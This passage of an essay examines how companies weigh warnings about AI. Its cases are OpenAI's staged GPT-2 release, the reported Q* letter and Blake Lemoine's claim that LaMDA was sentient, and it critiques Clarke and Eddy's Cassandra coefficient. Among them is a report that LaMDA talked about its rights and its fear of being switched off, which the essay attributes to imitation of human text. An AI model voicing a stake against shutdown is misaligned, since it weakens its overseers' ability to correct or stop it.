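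In a March 2025 post on its approach to safety, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's power. It connected this caution with an old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap and that people had to prepare by practising on weaker systems. OpenAI now expects gradual progress and prefers the iterative deployment that David Robinson criticised.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and had been closely involved in the GPT-2 discussions, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that nobody had based the decision on a sudden leap to AGI, and that releasing the model in stages and learning from each one was an early example of the approach OpenAI now praises. He also said that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. He worried more that OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern,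 and would act only on "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers."

Brundage has the stronger argument, though he was defending a decision he had helped to make. Even if OpenAI is right that GPT-2 did little harm, it may still have been right to wait. Suppose that in February 2019 there was a 5% chance of serious misuse, and that a staged release would have averted a fifth of the harm by giving people time to prepare. Then p × r is 0.01, and the delay was worthwhile if the harm would have been more than 100 times the loss from waiting. Waiting nine months for the largest version of a program that often produced nonsense was not a great loss. The same delay would cost far more today, when customers pay for each new model, but the possible harm has also grown.

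### Q\* and LaMDA

In November 2023, just after OpenAI had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. According to two unnamed people, the researchers warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought that a project called Q\* (pronounced "Q star") might be a step towards AGI, although at the time it could only solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge then quoted someone who said the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough, and Helen Toner did not cite a technical advance as a reason in her later account of the dismissal.

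The research seems to have been important. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. In September, the company released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and nearly all leading models now do something similar. The researchers were right if they predicted that this method would make AI much more capable, but wrong if they thought that Q\* itself was about to endanger humanity. No one has published their letter or shown that it asked the board to do anything, so we can't tell whether anyone overruled them or whether their warning was right.

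Blake Lemoine's claim that Google's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, meaning able to feel, is much better documented. In autumn 2021 Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began testing whether LaMDA would use hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe it was sentient after it talked to him about its rights and its fear of being switched off. In April 2022 he shared a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" with executives. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it.

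Google said ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. He took his story to The Washington Post in June. Google put him on leave and dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. This is a clear case of an overruled warning, and its written record predates the public dispute.

The evidence in that record is weak. LaMDA had learned from human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings, so it would produce such descriptions whether or not it had feelings itself. Google pointed out that such a program could also talk fluently about being an ice-cream dinosaur. Lemoine himself said there was no scientific framework for deciding the question and that his opinion came from his religious beliefs.

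Most researchers thought he was wrong, and they were probably right. But no later event can settle the question the way a crash can settle a warning about a car. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that the language models of the time had a low but not zero chance of being conscious, perhaps under 10%. He thought the chance was considerably higher for systems that might follow within a decade.

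OpenAI heeded the warning about GPT-2, the Q\* letter isn't public, and Lemoine's claim may never be settled. It is surprisingly hard to find a famous AI warning that a company clearly overruled and that later events clearly refuted. The selection effect could explain this, but so could a real shortage of such warnings, and we can't tell which from public cases alone.

### The Cassandra coefficient

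*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, offers managers a way to judge warnings before the outcome is known. Clarke, a former head of counter-terrorism for the US government, had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. The book describes other people whose warnings went unheeded, including Harry Markopolos, who repeatedly told the US financial regulator that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, and Ivor van Heerden, who warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans.

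From such cases Clarke and Eddy drew up what they call the Cassandra coefficient. Despite the name, it is a list of questions and not a number. The questions cover four things:

- **The warning:** for example, whether people dismiss it because nothing like it has happened before, or because it sounds outlandish.
- **The decision-makers:** whether responsibility is spread among so many people that nobody acts, and whether the subject is too complex for them.
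- **The person giving the warning:** whether they are a proven expert who reasons from data.
- **The critics:** whether they have money or reputation at stake, or reject the warning without knowing the field.

Clarke and Eddy think people should take a case more seriously the more of these features it has. They also applied the questions to warnings that had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's about superintelligent AI.

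Clarke and Eddy derived the list mainly from people who had turned out to be right, but a feature is useful for predicting only if it is more common among sound warnings than among mistaken ones. Suppose 10 warnings in 100 are sound, and eight of those 10 seemed outlandish. If 72 of the 90 mistaken warnings also seemed outlandish, then eight of the 80 outlandish warnings are sound. That is still 10%, so knowing that a warning seems outlandish doesn't help the manager. If only 36 of the mistaken warnings seemed outlandish, then eight in 44 are sound, or 18%. To know which case is closer to the truth, Clarke and Eddy would have needed a collection of forgotten warnings that came to nothing.

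Many of their questions concern why people ignore warnings, not whether the warnings are true. Lemoine does well on several of them. His claim was outlandish and unprecedented, the people who rejected it worked for a company with a product to protect, and he felt a strong personal duty to speak. A manager who relied on those questions would have taken him more seriously than Miller, whose complaint about inattentive drivers was not outlandish.

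The questions about expertise and data are more promising, because Miller's email would score well above Lemoine's document on them, but a person who does well on them can still be wrong. Meredith Whitney, a banking analyst whom Clarke and Eddy include among their Cassandras, became famous in 2007 for seeing how much trouble the bank Citigroup was in. In December 2010 she predicted that dozens of American cities and other local borrowers would default on their debts within a year, costing investors hundreds of billions of dollars, but nothing close to that happened.

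The Cassandra coefficient is therefore a reasonable checklist for a manager about to dismiss a warning, especially the questions about whether anyone is responsible for acting on it. It can't be used to estimate the p in the rule until someone tests it. A company could test it by scoring every serious objection on the day it arrives and comparing the scores with what happened two or three years later. The fears about unreleased models that Axios reported in November 2026 would suit a first test, if someone scores them before the models come out.
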